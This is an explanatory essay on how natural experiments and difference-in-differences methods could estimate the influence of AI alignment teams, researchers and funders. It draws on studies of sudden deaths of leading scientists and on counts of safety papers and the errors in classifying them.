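# Natural experiments for measuring the influence of alignment groups and researchers

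## How could anyone show that an alignment group changed what happened?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Teams at AI companies, non-profit organisations and universities do this research, and philanthropic funders pay for part of it. Nobody can rerun the past decade without these people to see whether they changed the course of AI. Economists and medical researchers with the same problem look for a natural experiment, which is an event outside the investigator's control that affects some people or organisations and not others, for reasons unrelated to how they would otherwise have fared. Possible examples are a company dissolving its alignment team, a senior researcher leaving, or a funder ending its support. If the event fits the definition, what happens next can show what the team, the researcher or the funding had been contributing.

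### The dispute over interpretability

People already argue about the influence of alignment groups, and interpretability is a useful first example because both sides have some evidence. Interpretability research tries to understand what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Its mechanistic branch tries to work out the network's internal computations, roughly as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program. Supporters of the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers and funders who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, credit that community with starting this research, or at least with bringing it forward. Sceptics reply that companies would have done the work anyway, because customers don't want a black box.

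The history partly supports the sceptics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of networks' internals back to the 1980s, long before a safety-motivated programme existed. For language models, *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) dates focused academic work to 2016, with a dedicated workshop from 2018 and a track at the main computational-linguistics conference from 2020. The safety-linked researchers turned from images to language only in 2021, and established academics complained that the newcomers were reinventing old tools.

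AI companies also have a commercial motive to work on interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. But in the same passage he urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it, which he would have less reason to do if their customers were already demanding it.

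In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined why companies might invest in interpretability. They reasoned that most customers barely notice the work, though it may help with hiring. Rules that require explainable decisions would favor a company that understands its models, but progress in interpretability might also hasten rules that companies would find burdensome. Better-understood models may also be easier to improve, an indirect benefit of unknown size. The commercial appeal of training on human feedback is more obvious, since this technique, first developed for safety, also makes chatbots more helpful. Interpretability made up about a quarter of the 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The report lists 17 interpretability papers in one place, 12 of them from Anthropic,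 and 19 in another. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the focus may owe more to Anthropic's particular values and history than to incentives that all companies share. Anthropic's large share fits that explanation, but the count covers only what the companies chose to publish.

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both published in the older academic field, also credit the safety-linked community with the field's new popularity and much of its recent growth.

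The claim that "the safety community gave us interpretability" is hard to settle partly because it can mean that the community produced certain results, that the results would not exist without it, or that they would have come later. For example, Anthropic certainly produced results with sparse autoencoders, a method that separates the tangled activity inside a network into cleaner features that a person can read. But Amodei writes that his colleagues discovered this use of the method "in parallel with others", and Barez and colleagues point out that it rests on decades of earlier work in signal processing and neuroscience-inspired coding. So it is hard to argue that the discovery depended on Anthropic, and Anthropic probably didn't bring it forward by much. Anthropic may still have led more people to work on the method, since Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a flurry of follow-up work after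 its 2023 paper.

Anyone who claims that a group had influence also has to specify whether they are imagining the world without one organization, one researcher or the whole safety community. Chris Olah, who coined the term mechanistic interpretability, worked on it at Google and then at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Without Anthropic, he might have continued that work at OpenAI. Without Olah, others might have filled part of the gap, perhaps with money from the same funders. Those funders would also be missing if the whole safety community were. If the other researchers who found the same use for sparse autoencoders belonged to that community, their parallel discovery is evidence against Anthropic's importance but not against the community's.

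### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians write this down with potential outcomes. Let Y be some outcome for a person, team, company or field, for example papers per year. Y(1) is the value that Y takes if the event happens, and Y(0) is the value that it takes if the event does not. The effect of the event is

Y(1) − Y(0)

and nobody ever sees both terms. For a team that lost its leader, the record contains Y(1). Y(0) is the counterfactual, what would have happened to the same team had the leader stayed, and someone has to estimate it. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a survey of the methods that economists use for this, define the usual target as the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over the treated units, meaning the units that the event hit.

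The notation helps separate two claims in the interpretability dispute. One is that the result would never have appeared without the group. The other is that the group brought the result forward, and it would still have appeared later without the group. In that case, the group's effect is large for a while and then shrinks to zero. A single measurement two years after the event cannot distinguish these claims.

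Another difficulty is that most of the events in this subject remove a group, and removing a group does not reveal the full effect of having added it. If Anthropic dissolved its interpretability team tomorrow, the loss would show what the team adds now, with a large field already around it, but not what the field would look like had the team never existed. The team's papers, the people it trained and the enthusiasm it created would all still be there.

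### Why before-and-after is not enough

The simplest estimate of Y(0) is what the unit was doing before the event. This works only if nothing else was changing, and in AI nearly everything was. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the study of language models' internals grew as a new network design, the transformer, became dominant in language processing and made people curious about how it worked. That growth would have raised the output of any group active at the time. A before-and-after comparison therefore overstates the effect of founding a group just before the boom. It also misses losses, because a team whose output stays level while everyone else's rises has fallen behind without any change in its own record.

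Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in comparison units, which the event did not hit, from the change in the treated units over the same period:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

In an example with invented numbers, a senior researcher leaves a company. Her former colleagues go from publishing 4.0 papers a year each to 3.4, while researchers elsewhere with similar records go from 4.0 to 4.4.

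| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues of the departed researcher | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Matched researchers elsewhere | 4.0 | 4.4 | +0.4 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −1.0 |

A before-and-after comparison gives a loss of 0.6 papers a year. Difference-in-differences gives a loss of 1.0, because the colleagues' output would presumably have risen to 4.4, as the comparison researchers' output also rose. That 4.4 is the estimate of Y(0), calculated by adding the comparison researchers' growth to the colleagues' own starting level. The 1.0 estimate therefore depends on the assumption that both groups would have grown by the same amount.

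### What has to be true

Parallel trends is the assumption that, without the event, average outcomes in the treated and comparison groups would have changed by the same amount. In symbols, the average of Y(0) after minus Y(0) before is the same in both groups. The groups can start at different levels, so a company's researchers can publish more papers than the comparison group, as long as both groups' output would have changed equally without the event. The assumption fails if the leader left because the team was already in decline, since the decline would have continued with or without her.

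Roth and colleagues warn that trends that are parallel in absolute numbers are generally not parallel in percentages, and vice versa, which matters in a fast-growing field. Suppose the comparison researchers in the example had gone from 2.0 papers to 2.2. That is a gain of 0.2 papers, which puts the effect of the departure at −0.8. It is also a gain of 10%, which would have taken the colleagues from 4.0 to 4.4 and puts the effect at −1.0 again. The data can't establish which estimate is right, so the investigator needs a reason to prefer one.

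The design also assumes no anticipation, meaning that the event changes nothing before it happens. People inside a company often know that a departure or a reorganisation is coming. Suppose rumours had already reduced the colleagues' output to 3.7 papers in the "before" year. Their measured fall is then 0.3, and the formula returns −0.7 instead of −1.0 because the baseline already includes part of the damage. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) makes this precise by separating the decision from its execution. If the trends would have been parallel had nobody made the decision, the formula gives the true effect minus any effect the decision had before it was carried out. An investigator who knows when insiders learned of the plan can move the "before" period to an earlier date.

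Another problem is interference, where an event at one unit changes the outcomes of others, including the comparison units. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) rules this out by assuming that a unit's outcomes depend only on its own treatment. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) makes a closely related assumption, that the recorded outcome of an untreated unit is its outcome without treatment. These assumptions are hard to defend in alignment research. If the departed researcher joins the comparison researchers' employer and helps them, she causes part of their rise to 4.4, and the estimated loss is too big. If the comparison researchers had also relied on her ideas, her departure lowers their output too. If they would have reached 4.6 had she stayed, the true loss to her colleagues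 is 1.2 papers, but the formula still gives 1.0.

This assumption causes the most trouble in the interpretability case. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe an influence over the whole field, in which the safety-linked community made the subject popular and the older academic researchers took up its vocabulary in response. Difference-in-differences cancels anything that moves both groups equally. Comparing safety-linked with academic interpretability researchers would therefore subtract much of the effect in question, and could give an estimate of zero even if the safety-linked community had transformed the subject.

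### Looking year by year

An event study makes a separate difference-in-differences estimate for each period before and after the event, usually relative to the last period before it. The estimates after the event show whether an effect is immediate or gradual and whether it fades, which is necessary to tell a delay from a permanent loss. If the estimates before the event show that the two groups were already diverging, the parallel-trends assumption is doubtful.

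Flat trends before an event are reassuring, but they can't establish the assumption, which is about what would have happened afterward without the event. Roth and colleagues borrow an example: boys and girls grow in height along parallel lines until about 13 and then diverge, but this doesn't show that bar mitzvahs, which take place at that age, make boys taller. In AI, a new model released in the same month as a departure could cause a change that is wrongly attributed to the departure.

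Noise is the other difficulty. Suppose an event has no effect, but the treated group falls behind the comparison group at the same steady rate before and after it. If the data are so noisy that a test of the earlier years detects this trend only half the time, then a test of the later years will falsely show an effect half the time, well above the 5% false-alarm rate that researchers normally accept. Roth and colleagues report simulations, calibrated to papers in three leading economics journals, in which steady trends that the usual test would miss half the time often produced errors at least as large as the estimated effects.

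They also describe a more honest practice, which is to report how wrong the assumption would have to be for the conclusion to fail. Suppose that in the invented example the biggest gap between the two groups' trends in any earlier year was 0.2 papers. If the gap after the event could be just as big, the effect lies between −1.2 and −0.8, before any allowance for noise. The gap would have to be five times the biggest earlier one to account for the whole loss.

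### What people have studied so far

Nobody seems to have published a study that applies difference-in-differences, or a similar design, to an alignment group. Two searches of preprints and one of the wider web found none, though a longer search might find one.

The closest example comes from computer security. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies Project Glasswing, a programme that gave software vendors a frontier AI model to search their own code for vulnerabilities. It uses difference-in-differences to measure how the programme affected outside researchers who had been searching the same code. For the 981 researchers who had done more than half of their 2024 work there, the effect was about one fewer vulnerability found in that code every two years. These researchers moved to other code instead of quitting. Their chance of being active in a given month stayed the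 same, and their total output, if anything, rose, though the evidence for the rise is weak. The year-by-year logic also helps here, over a shorter period. Total output did not change at the launch and rose only after the programme expanded in June 2026, when the move to other code sped up.

That result is a warning for anyone studying a dissolved alignment team, because a count of the old team's papers would show a loss even if its members were doing the same work elsewhere. It also shows how interference arises, since any people in the comparison group who already worked on the other code now have new competitors.

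*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) treats an entire discipline as the treated unit. It compares new entries in the mathematics section of the arXiv preprint server with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other sections chosen to track mathematics before 2026. From January to August 2026, mathematics had 47,127 new entries, 11.9% more than the 42,113 predicted from the blend. In each of the four preceding years, the gap was under 2%. This study also measures the effect of AI on researchers rather than the effect of an alignment group, but it shows that the method can work with a single treated field when there are decent comparisons and several years of earlier data.

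Alignment organisations have mostly had a different sort of impact assessment. Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, commissioned by the camp's organisers, surveyed and tracked participants in a short programme that introduces people to safety research. It estimated that 5–10% of them plausibly become safety researchers. The stated aim was to count researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, which requires estimating Y(0). People who apply to a safety camp are already interested, and following their careers cannot show what they would have done without the camp. Comparing them with similar people who did not attend might show this.

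Histories have the same gap. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the founding of Anthropic the dominant personnel event in frontier AI and lists what its researchers went on to contribute. The list is good evidence of who produced what, but it doesn't show how much of that work they would have produced at OpenAI.

### Which events might serve

Departures of senior staff are the most visible candidates for natural experiments. *Pathways to AGI* recounts those of Mira Murati and Lilian Weng, who left OpenAI in September and November 2024, and of Jan Leike, who went to Anthropic. But the people who founded Anthropic left because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety, and that disagreement could have changed OpenAI's safety work even if they had stayed, so their departure may not explain later changes. Dissolving a whole team is a bigger shock, but the company's reasons for doing it could also have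 changed its safety work even if the team had remained.

A funder's withdrawal affects many grantees at once, some much more than others. Saphra and Wiegreffe in effect predict one such case: if the alignment community turns away from interpretability, some generous funding could disappear and many researchers may leave, while others are likely to carry on. A company that restricts publication also creates a sudden change, but a fall in papers may mean only that the work is no longer published. Programmes that rank their applicants allow a comparison between people who just got in and people who just missed, since the two groups should be very similar.

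The sudden death of a leading scientist comes closest to a natural experiment, because colleagues rarely expect it and its timing is seldom related to how their research was going. Alignment research is too young and too small to have many such cases, but older sciences have had enough for economists to study statistically.

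## What happened in other sciences when a leading researcher was suddenly lost?

Most of the evidence comes from medical research. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the coauthors of eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% relative to that of similar researchers whose eminent coauthor had lived, and it did not recover.

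### Why a sudden death makes a good experiment

Good researchers tend to choose one another as collaborators, so a scientist with a famous coauthor may publish a lot because of the coauthor, or may have attracted the coauthor by publishing a lot. The coauthor's sudden death, from a heart attack or car crash for example, helps to separate these explanations because it ends the collaboration without warning, regardless of how the survivor's research was going.

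To find enough such deaths, the investigators started with 10,349 elite scientists, about 5% of the profession. Each met at least one of seven criteria, such as very large research grants, very high citation counts or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Career totals favour older people, so some criteria were designed to include rising researchers, such as winners of early-career prizes. Of the 10,349, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still publishing or winning grants. Obituaries usually gave the cause of death, and where they didn't, the investigators asked former collaborators. They excluded 136 people whose colleagues could have expected the death, which left 112 "stars". On average, these stars died at 57 and had about 140 papers and 47 faculty coauthors.

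A computer program then searched PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, for everyone who had written with a star, and looked up each name in an annual roster of medical-school faculty. It found 5,267 coauthors. The investigators could match 5,064 of them with comparison researchers who had written with stars who had not died. They based the matches on career stage, the path of each researcher's output up to the death, how much and how recently each had written with their star, and that star's citations.

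Output here means papers per year, with each paper weighted by its journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite the journal's average article. This is crude, since a forgotten article in a leading journal scores as highly as a famous one. In simplified form, the statistical model is

expected output = exp(β × D + career stage + calendar year + pair)

where D is 1 for a bereaved coauthor in the years after the death and 0 otherwise. The other terms allow for a scientist's age, for the general growth in publishing, and for everything permanent about a particular coauthor and star. The estimate of β was −0.086, and 1 − exp(−0.086) is a fall of 8.2%. Because the terms sit inside an exponential, the model assumes parallel trends in percentages and not in absolute numbers of papers. That is sensible when some coauthors publish many times more than others.

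The 8.2% fall includes papers that the coauthor would have written with the star, which were bound to stop. Excluding joint papers, the fall is 5.3%, so the coauthors' other work declined too. Even with 112 deaths, the 95% range around the 8.2% estimate is wide, from about 4% to 13%.

In the year-by-year estimates, the loss grew steadily and became statistically significant only three or four years after the death. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors needed a while to use up the star's last ideas, and that many would not have felt the absence until they next applied for a grant. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, usually run for three to five years. Grief would instead have produced a sharp fall followed by a recovery. An investigator who stopped after two years would probably have reported no effect.

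The result is odd because most of these coauthors were not close to the star. On average, they had written fewer than three papers with the star, the last of them about nine years before the death. The method might therefore have been picking up an ordinary decline that follows any collaboration with a famous scientist. To check, the investigators ran a placebo test, which repeats the analysis where no event occurred. They gave the 5,064 comparison researchers invented death dates for their living stars and found an effect very close to zero. They also worried that the real deaths had affected the comparison group, because the coauthors of elite scientists make up 65% of the profession and many comparison researchers must have had some link to the dead star's circle. Removing the pairs with the closest links did not change the result.

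### An earlier estimate was twice as large

An earlier draft of the study that gave the 5 to 8% figure (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2007) reported that coauthors lost 8 to 18% of their output after a sudden death. That draft used 137 deaths, 57 of them sudden and 80 anticipated.

Much of that range comes from the comparison group. Adding one raised the draft's estimate for sudden deaths from roughly 10% to 18%, an increase about as large as the entire effect in the later version. To build the group, the investigators found living stars who resembled the dead ones and used those stars' coauthors, who differed somewhat from the bereaved coauthors. For instance, the comparison coauthors published about five fewer papers over their careers and were slightly less likely to hold NIH funding. In the later version, which matched coauthors one by one, adding the comparison group barely changed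 the estimate, from 8.8% to 8.2%. The two versions also used different sets of deaths, so better matching may not explain the whole revision.

The draft also covers deaths that colleagues had some warning of, most of them from cancer and usually with no more than a few years' notice. Azoulay and colleagues describe the results for these deaths as weaker than those for sudden deaths but generally consistent with them. Weaker results would be expected if coauthors had started to make other arrangements, since part of the adjustment would then fall in the "before" period. But the results are weaker mainly in the estimates without a comparison group. With the group added, the average loss was about 18% for both anticipated and sudden deaths, so the draft can't show how much difference the warning made.

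### Shared ideas and shared buildings

Why would a coauthor's death cause a researcher to publish less, even if the two last wrote together nine years earlier? The answer suggests where to look for the influence of a lost colleague in alignment research.

The closest and most recent collaborators should have suffered most if teams had lost a skill they could not replace, but their extra losses were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Azoulay and colleagues also found no significantly larger losses among coauthors of stars who had sat on NIH review panels or stood at the centre of the collaboration network, or among the stars' former trainees. This is evidence against the idea that coauthors suffered from losing a famous patron who could steer grants and introductions towards them.

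Physical proximity made no clear difference either. About 12% of the bereaved coauthors worked at the star's institution, and they lost no more than coauthors elsewhere. This result is hard to interpret because the estimate combines several effects. A local coauthor loses the star's conversation and protection in fights over laboratory space, but the institution may compensate by giving the survivors extra help.

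Working on the same problems did seem to matter. Librarians tag every paper in PubMed with terms from a dictionary of about 25,000, and the investigators used these tags to measure how much a coauthor's separate work overlapped with the star's in the five years before the death. Their coefficients imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of coauthors with the most overlap, compared with about 6% for the rest. The fall was also larger when the star was among the most heavily cited, but not when the star was among the best funded. Coauthors whose only link with the star was a place in the middle of the same long author lists had no net fall.

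This is limited support for the idea that coauthors had relied on the star for ideas and then lost that source. The difference by overlap is only just significant at the usual 5% level, and the difference by citations is not. Azoulay and colleagues call the case circumstantial, and they could not rule out other forms of patronage, such as a star's influence over journal editors.

### Newcomers move in

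Everyone in that study had coauthored papers with the star, so it could not show what happened to other researchers. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied those researchers in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* The title comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die.

The investigators studied subfields instead of people. For each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used a PubMed algorithm to find the other papers closest to it in content. For a 1998 paper on how budding yeast forms spores, from the biologist Ira Herskowitz's laboratory, the algorithm found 72 related papers. It compares keywords, titles and abstracts, but not citations or collaborations, so it doesn't favour papers by the star's friends. The 452 deaths yielded 3,076 subfields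 that had lost a star. For comparison, the investigators built another 31,142 subfields around similar papers from the same journals and years, whose senior authors were stars who had not died. They left the stars' own papers out of the counts.

| Papers in the subfield by | Share before the death | Change after the death |
|---|---|---|
| The star's past collaborators | 11% | −20.7% |
| Everyone else | 89% | +8.6% |
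| All authors | 100% | +5.2% (not statistically significant) |

The rows are consistent because collaborators wrote only about a ninth of the papers. The 20.7% fall in their output lowers the subfield's total by about 2%, while the 8.6% rise in everyone else's output raises it by nearly 8%. Both changes grew over time, and the two sets of subfields had followed similar trends before the deaths.

Collaborators' output fell far more in this study than the 5 to 8% reported in *Superstar Extinction*. *Superstar Extinction* counted all of a coauthor's publications, weighted by journal, while this study counts only papers in the star's subfield. Some collaborators probably moved to other subjects as well as publishing less.

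The new papers came largely from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive, though they were not necessarily beginners. They worked on the subfield's mainstream questions but drew on more recent research and mostly did not build on the star's work. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed.

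Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had waited because they were reluctant to challenge a famous figure in that person's own field. Few stars seem to have been able to keep rivals out by controlling grants or journals, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on an NIH review panel and only three had edited a journal. Consistent with reluctance, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more heavily cited half of the stars, and by only about 4%, which could be chance, after the deaths of the others. Survivors could also keep outsiders out. Growth in outsiders' papers seemed weaker where the star's collaborators had influence over grants, or where the remaining researchers formed a tight clique. Many of these differences are not statistically significant, and the investigators treat them as correlations because the deaths did not randomly assign stars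 to different kinds of field.

Science as a whole may not have gained from the entry of newcomers, because their total output stayed the same. The papers they added in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere, much as the security researchers displaced by Project Glasswing moved to other code. In the abstract of an earlier version, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published paper, they are more cautious and note that a dominant leader might help a young field by getting everyone to build on the same assumptions and methods, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks.

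These results also show that comparing the collaborators with other researchers in the same subfield would have overstated the collaborators' loss of output. The others' output rose because of the death, so the comparison would have given a loss of about 27% instead of 21%. The same error could occur in alignment research if a lab's departure from a topic encourages its rivals to take it up.

### Losing someone helpful

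Both of these studies define a star by achievements such as papers, citations, patents and grants. But some people contribute mainly by improving other people's work. To identify them, Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, counted how often authors thanked each scientist in the acknowledgements of 50,541 articles in *The Journal of Immunology*. He then followed the coauthors of 149 immunologists who had died and compared them with the coauthors of matched immunologists who had not.

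When an immunologist died, coauthors' output fell most if the scientist had been helpful. Compared with the change after an ordinary immunologist's death, coauthors' journal-weighted output fell by 16% when the scientist had been both productive and helpful, and by 14% when the scientist had been helpful but not especially productive. It showed no clear change when the scientist had been productive but not helpful. The differences were in quality, since the number of papers fell no further for coauthors of helpful scientists than for those of ordinary ones. Losses were larger after the deaths of scientists whom others had thanked for advice and criticism than after the deaths of those thanked for materials, and thanks for technical assistance predicted no clear loss.

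The evidence for this finding is weaker than the percentages suggest. Only 17 of the 149 scientists were productive without being helpful. Oettl also calculated his margins of error as if each scientist-coauthor pair were independent, although all the coauthors of one scientist experienced the same death. Azoulay and colleagues allow for this by grouping coauthors by star, which usually gives wider margins. Authors sometimes thank people because they are important, and Oettl could not fully separate that from real help. He also could not reliably tell sudden deaths from expected ones, although the scientists' output had not declined before they died.

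The pattern extends beyond universities. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied 4,714 inventors who died early and found lasting losses among the people who had shared patents with them. Baruffaldi and Gaessler, in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, found that scientists' output also suffered for years after accidents destroyed their laboratory equipment.

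### The professors dismissed in Nazi Germany

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed professors because they were Jewish or politically unacceptable. Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals as a natural experiment, since they had nothing to do with how productive the professors' colleagues were. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he looked for effects on the scientists who stayed, both across whole departments and among those in the same department who shared a specialism. Oettl reports that Waldinger found no evidence of an effect at either level. But in *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger found that losing professors harmed doctoral students.

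The American results make the absence of an effect on department colleagues less surprising. Most colleagues in a department have never written a paper together, and many work on unrelated problems. Even the specialists may not have become less productive. In the American data, scientists who worked on the star's subject but had not collaborated with the star published more in the star's subfield after the death and about the same amount overall, so a study of their total output would have found no effect. Working on the same subject as a star may do little for scientists who have never collaborated with the star, and collaborators may gain little from also being in the same building.

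A professor who loses a colleague still has a laboratory, a reputation and other people to work with, while a student who loses a supervisor may lose the project, the training and the person who would have recommended them for a job. *Superstar Extinction* could not detect such losses among students because it covered only faculty. The former trainees it did include were already faculty when the star died, and they lost no more than other coauthors did. The harm to students may therefore depend on losing the supervisor during training.

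Other explanations are possible. German universities could have replaced some of the people they lost, or surviving colleagues could have inherited their resources. A study that finds no effect may also have missed a small one. Even so, an investigator who studied only a departed alignment researcher's colleagues in the same office might find no influence and miss the researcher's effect on junior staff and on collaborators at other institutions.

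### What the investigators had to work with

These studies were possible because medical research is a large field. Elite scientists numbered 10,349, and 25 years of data included 112 usable deaths, or about one for every 92 scientists. At that rate, a field with 500 equally prominent people would have five or six in the same period, and probably fewer if its members were younger. With only five deaths, the margin of error in *Superstar Extinction* would have been nearly five times as wide, too wide to distinguish an 8% loss from no loss.

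Size also made it easy to find comparisons. Azoulay and colleagues found a match for 96% of the bereaved coauthors, and the later study had about ten comparison subfields for every one that lost a star. The investigators also had good records. Using the faculty roster for 1975 to 2006, PubMed's record of papers and the NIH's record of grants, they could see each coauthor's output for at least four years before a death and three years after it. They needed the earlier years to check that the two groups had been following the same trend, and the later years to detect an effect that took three or four years to appear.

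The causes of loss were as useful as the numbers because they were unrelated to how well the research was going. A car crash does not depend on whether a laboratory's research is failing, and a government that dismisses professors for their ancestry is not responding to the quality of their colleagues' work. Researchers who leave for another employer are different, because they have reasons for going and may take their ideas and collaborators with them.

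These findings may not carry over to alignment research. Azoulay and colleagues warn that where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, the people who control access to it will probably favour insiders when a leader is gone. They also leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research, where the market influences what people work on. Both caveats apply to alignment work inside AI companies, where an outsider can't take over a line of research that requires access to an unreleased model. Output is also harder to measure than in medicine, where researchers publish in journals with known impact factors. Alignment researchers often post their work online without a journal, and companies can keep results private.

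## Which outcomes could show an effect on alignment research?

An alignment group reduces risk in several steps. Its members do research and publish papers, other researchers take up the ideas, companies use some of those ideas in the models they release, and those models then fail less often or less badly. Losing a team or a funder could affect any of these steps. The early steps are the easiest to measure, but the later ones matter more, because a paper makes AI systems safer only if someone uses it.

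Effects also become harder to detect along the chain. Suppose a team writes 5% of the papers on a topic, and losing its leader cuts its output by a fifth. The topic loses 1% of its papers, which would be hard to detect in a field whose output changes by far more than that every year. Any effect on how often deployed models fail would probably be smaller still, arrive years later and get mixed up with changes in how people use the models. A study therefore needs to measure outcomes at several steps, because it will probably find no effect on failures, and any effect it finds on papers may not matter.

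### Staff and papers

Staffing is the most direct measure of effort. An investigator can count the people working on safety from company web pages, professional profiles and the author lists of papers. The count falls as soon as a team is dissolved, but like a count of the team's papers, it misses former members who do the same work elsewhere. A company can also raise the count by giving existing engineers a new job title. Tracking individuals and recording what they work on takes longer but avoids both errors.

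Most of the existing data are counts of papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research around the world, trained a machine-learning model to identify articles on AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. A similar count, limited to three of the largest machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), found 9 safety papers for 2019 and 999 for 2026, although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. The 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues collected stop in July 2024, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

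| Count | What it covers | Years | Safety papers | Share of all papers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles in English | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| Three-conference count | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Delaney and colleagues | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | January 2022–July 2024 | 80 | not applicable |

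A single team publishes few papers. Eighty papers from three companies in 31 months is about ten per company per year, across every kind of safety research. With numbers this small, mistakes in collecting papers matter a lot. Delaney and colleagues' first version left out relevant papers because of a coding error, which they later corrected. A similar error affecting one company in one year could look like the effect of a departure.

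A study that counts papers also needs a rule for attributing them to organizations. In the three-conference count, Google DeepMind has 107 safety papers if one author from the company is enough, but 42 if the company must have led the work. Only the first count would show the loss of people who advise outside researchers.

A group's share of the field's papers allows for the field's growth, but it falls whenever others grow faster. A team that published 20 papers a year would have had 3.4% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted in 2024 and 1.6% in 2025. The whole safety community's share has fallen in a similar way. In the three-conference count, organisations and funders known for safety work produced or funded 5 of the 9 papers in 2019, and 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text was available. Their share fell from 56% to 16% while their output grew thirtyfold. If the community's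 own work attracted the newcomers, its falling share is partly a sign of success.

Investigators should also avoid combining different editions of a dataset. ETO's newer figures for 2019 to 2024 give the United States 11,829 articles and a 21% share, which implies a world total of roughly 56,000, but that total isn't comparable with the earlier 45,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains that the newer edition uses different years, more accurate data on where authors work and an expanded classification of research fields. Any of these changes could create a jump unrelated to an event in the same year.

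### How much the definition matters

Silva and Oduro count a paper as safety research if it is about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse or loss of control. They put the reliability of narrower systems in a separate category. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes robustness, uncertainty and formal verification.

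Silva and Oduro compared the two on papers that appear in both datasets. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, only 27.3% fell in the narrower safety category, while 31.0% were classed as reliability and 32.1% as general machine learning. Some of the general machine learning papers used safety vocabulary in a different sense. In reinforcement learning, for example, an agent learns by trial and error, and "safe" can mean that it explores cautiously. This kind of work is a large part of the literature that *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews, so a study using that literature would measure something quite different from the output of alignment teams.

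In a natural experiment, the broad definition makes an effect harder to see. Suppose an event removes 10% of the papers that both definitions accept, and no others. If those papers make up 27% of the broad total, that total falls by only 2.7%. But the narrow definition can miss useful work by researchers who have moved from alignment to reliability. It is sensible to choose the main definition before looking at the data, then report results under both.

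### What labelling errors do to an estimate

Even with an agreed definition, a classifier will get some papers wrong. Let p be the true share of a group's papers that are about safety, s the fraction of those papers that the classifier catches, and f the fraction of other papers that it wrongly calls safety. The share it reports is

s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p

If s and f are the same for the treated and comparison groups, both before and after the event, f cancels out of a difference-in-differences estimate, leaving the true effect multiplied by (s − f). Errors of this kind can therefore shrink a real effect but can't produce one where none exists. For example, if s is 0.8 and f is 0.02, a true loss of 10 percentage points appears as a loss of 7.8 points.

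Labelling errors distort a raw count more when safety papers are rare. With the same invented error rates and a true share of 2%, more than half of the papers labelled safety would be mislabelled. ETO warns that its model sometimes produces false positives, so its total is an estimate and its labels are a poor way to choose individual papers to study.

Silva and Oduro tested their labels by repeating the work with a second language model. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics. They agreed on 85% at the next step, which removes papers where safety or ethics is only a side note. Most papers pass this step, so two models labelling at random at the same rates would have agreed about 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. Another measure that is less sensitive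 to lopsided labels gave 0.79. One of the authors then read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed and sided with the study's main model on 29, but nobody checked for papers that both models got wrong.

Labeling error that changes with the event is much more dangerous than steady error. For example, the members of a dissolved alignment team might move to a product group and keep writing 20 papers a year on the same questions. If a classifier labeled 16 of the 20 as safety papers before the move but only 10 afterward, the data would show a loss of six safety papers a year even though the research hadn't changed.

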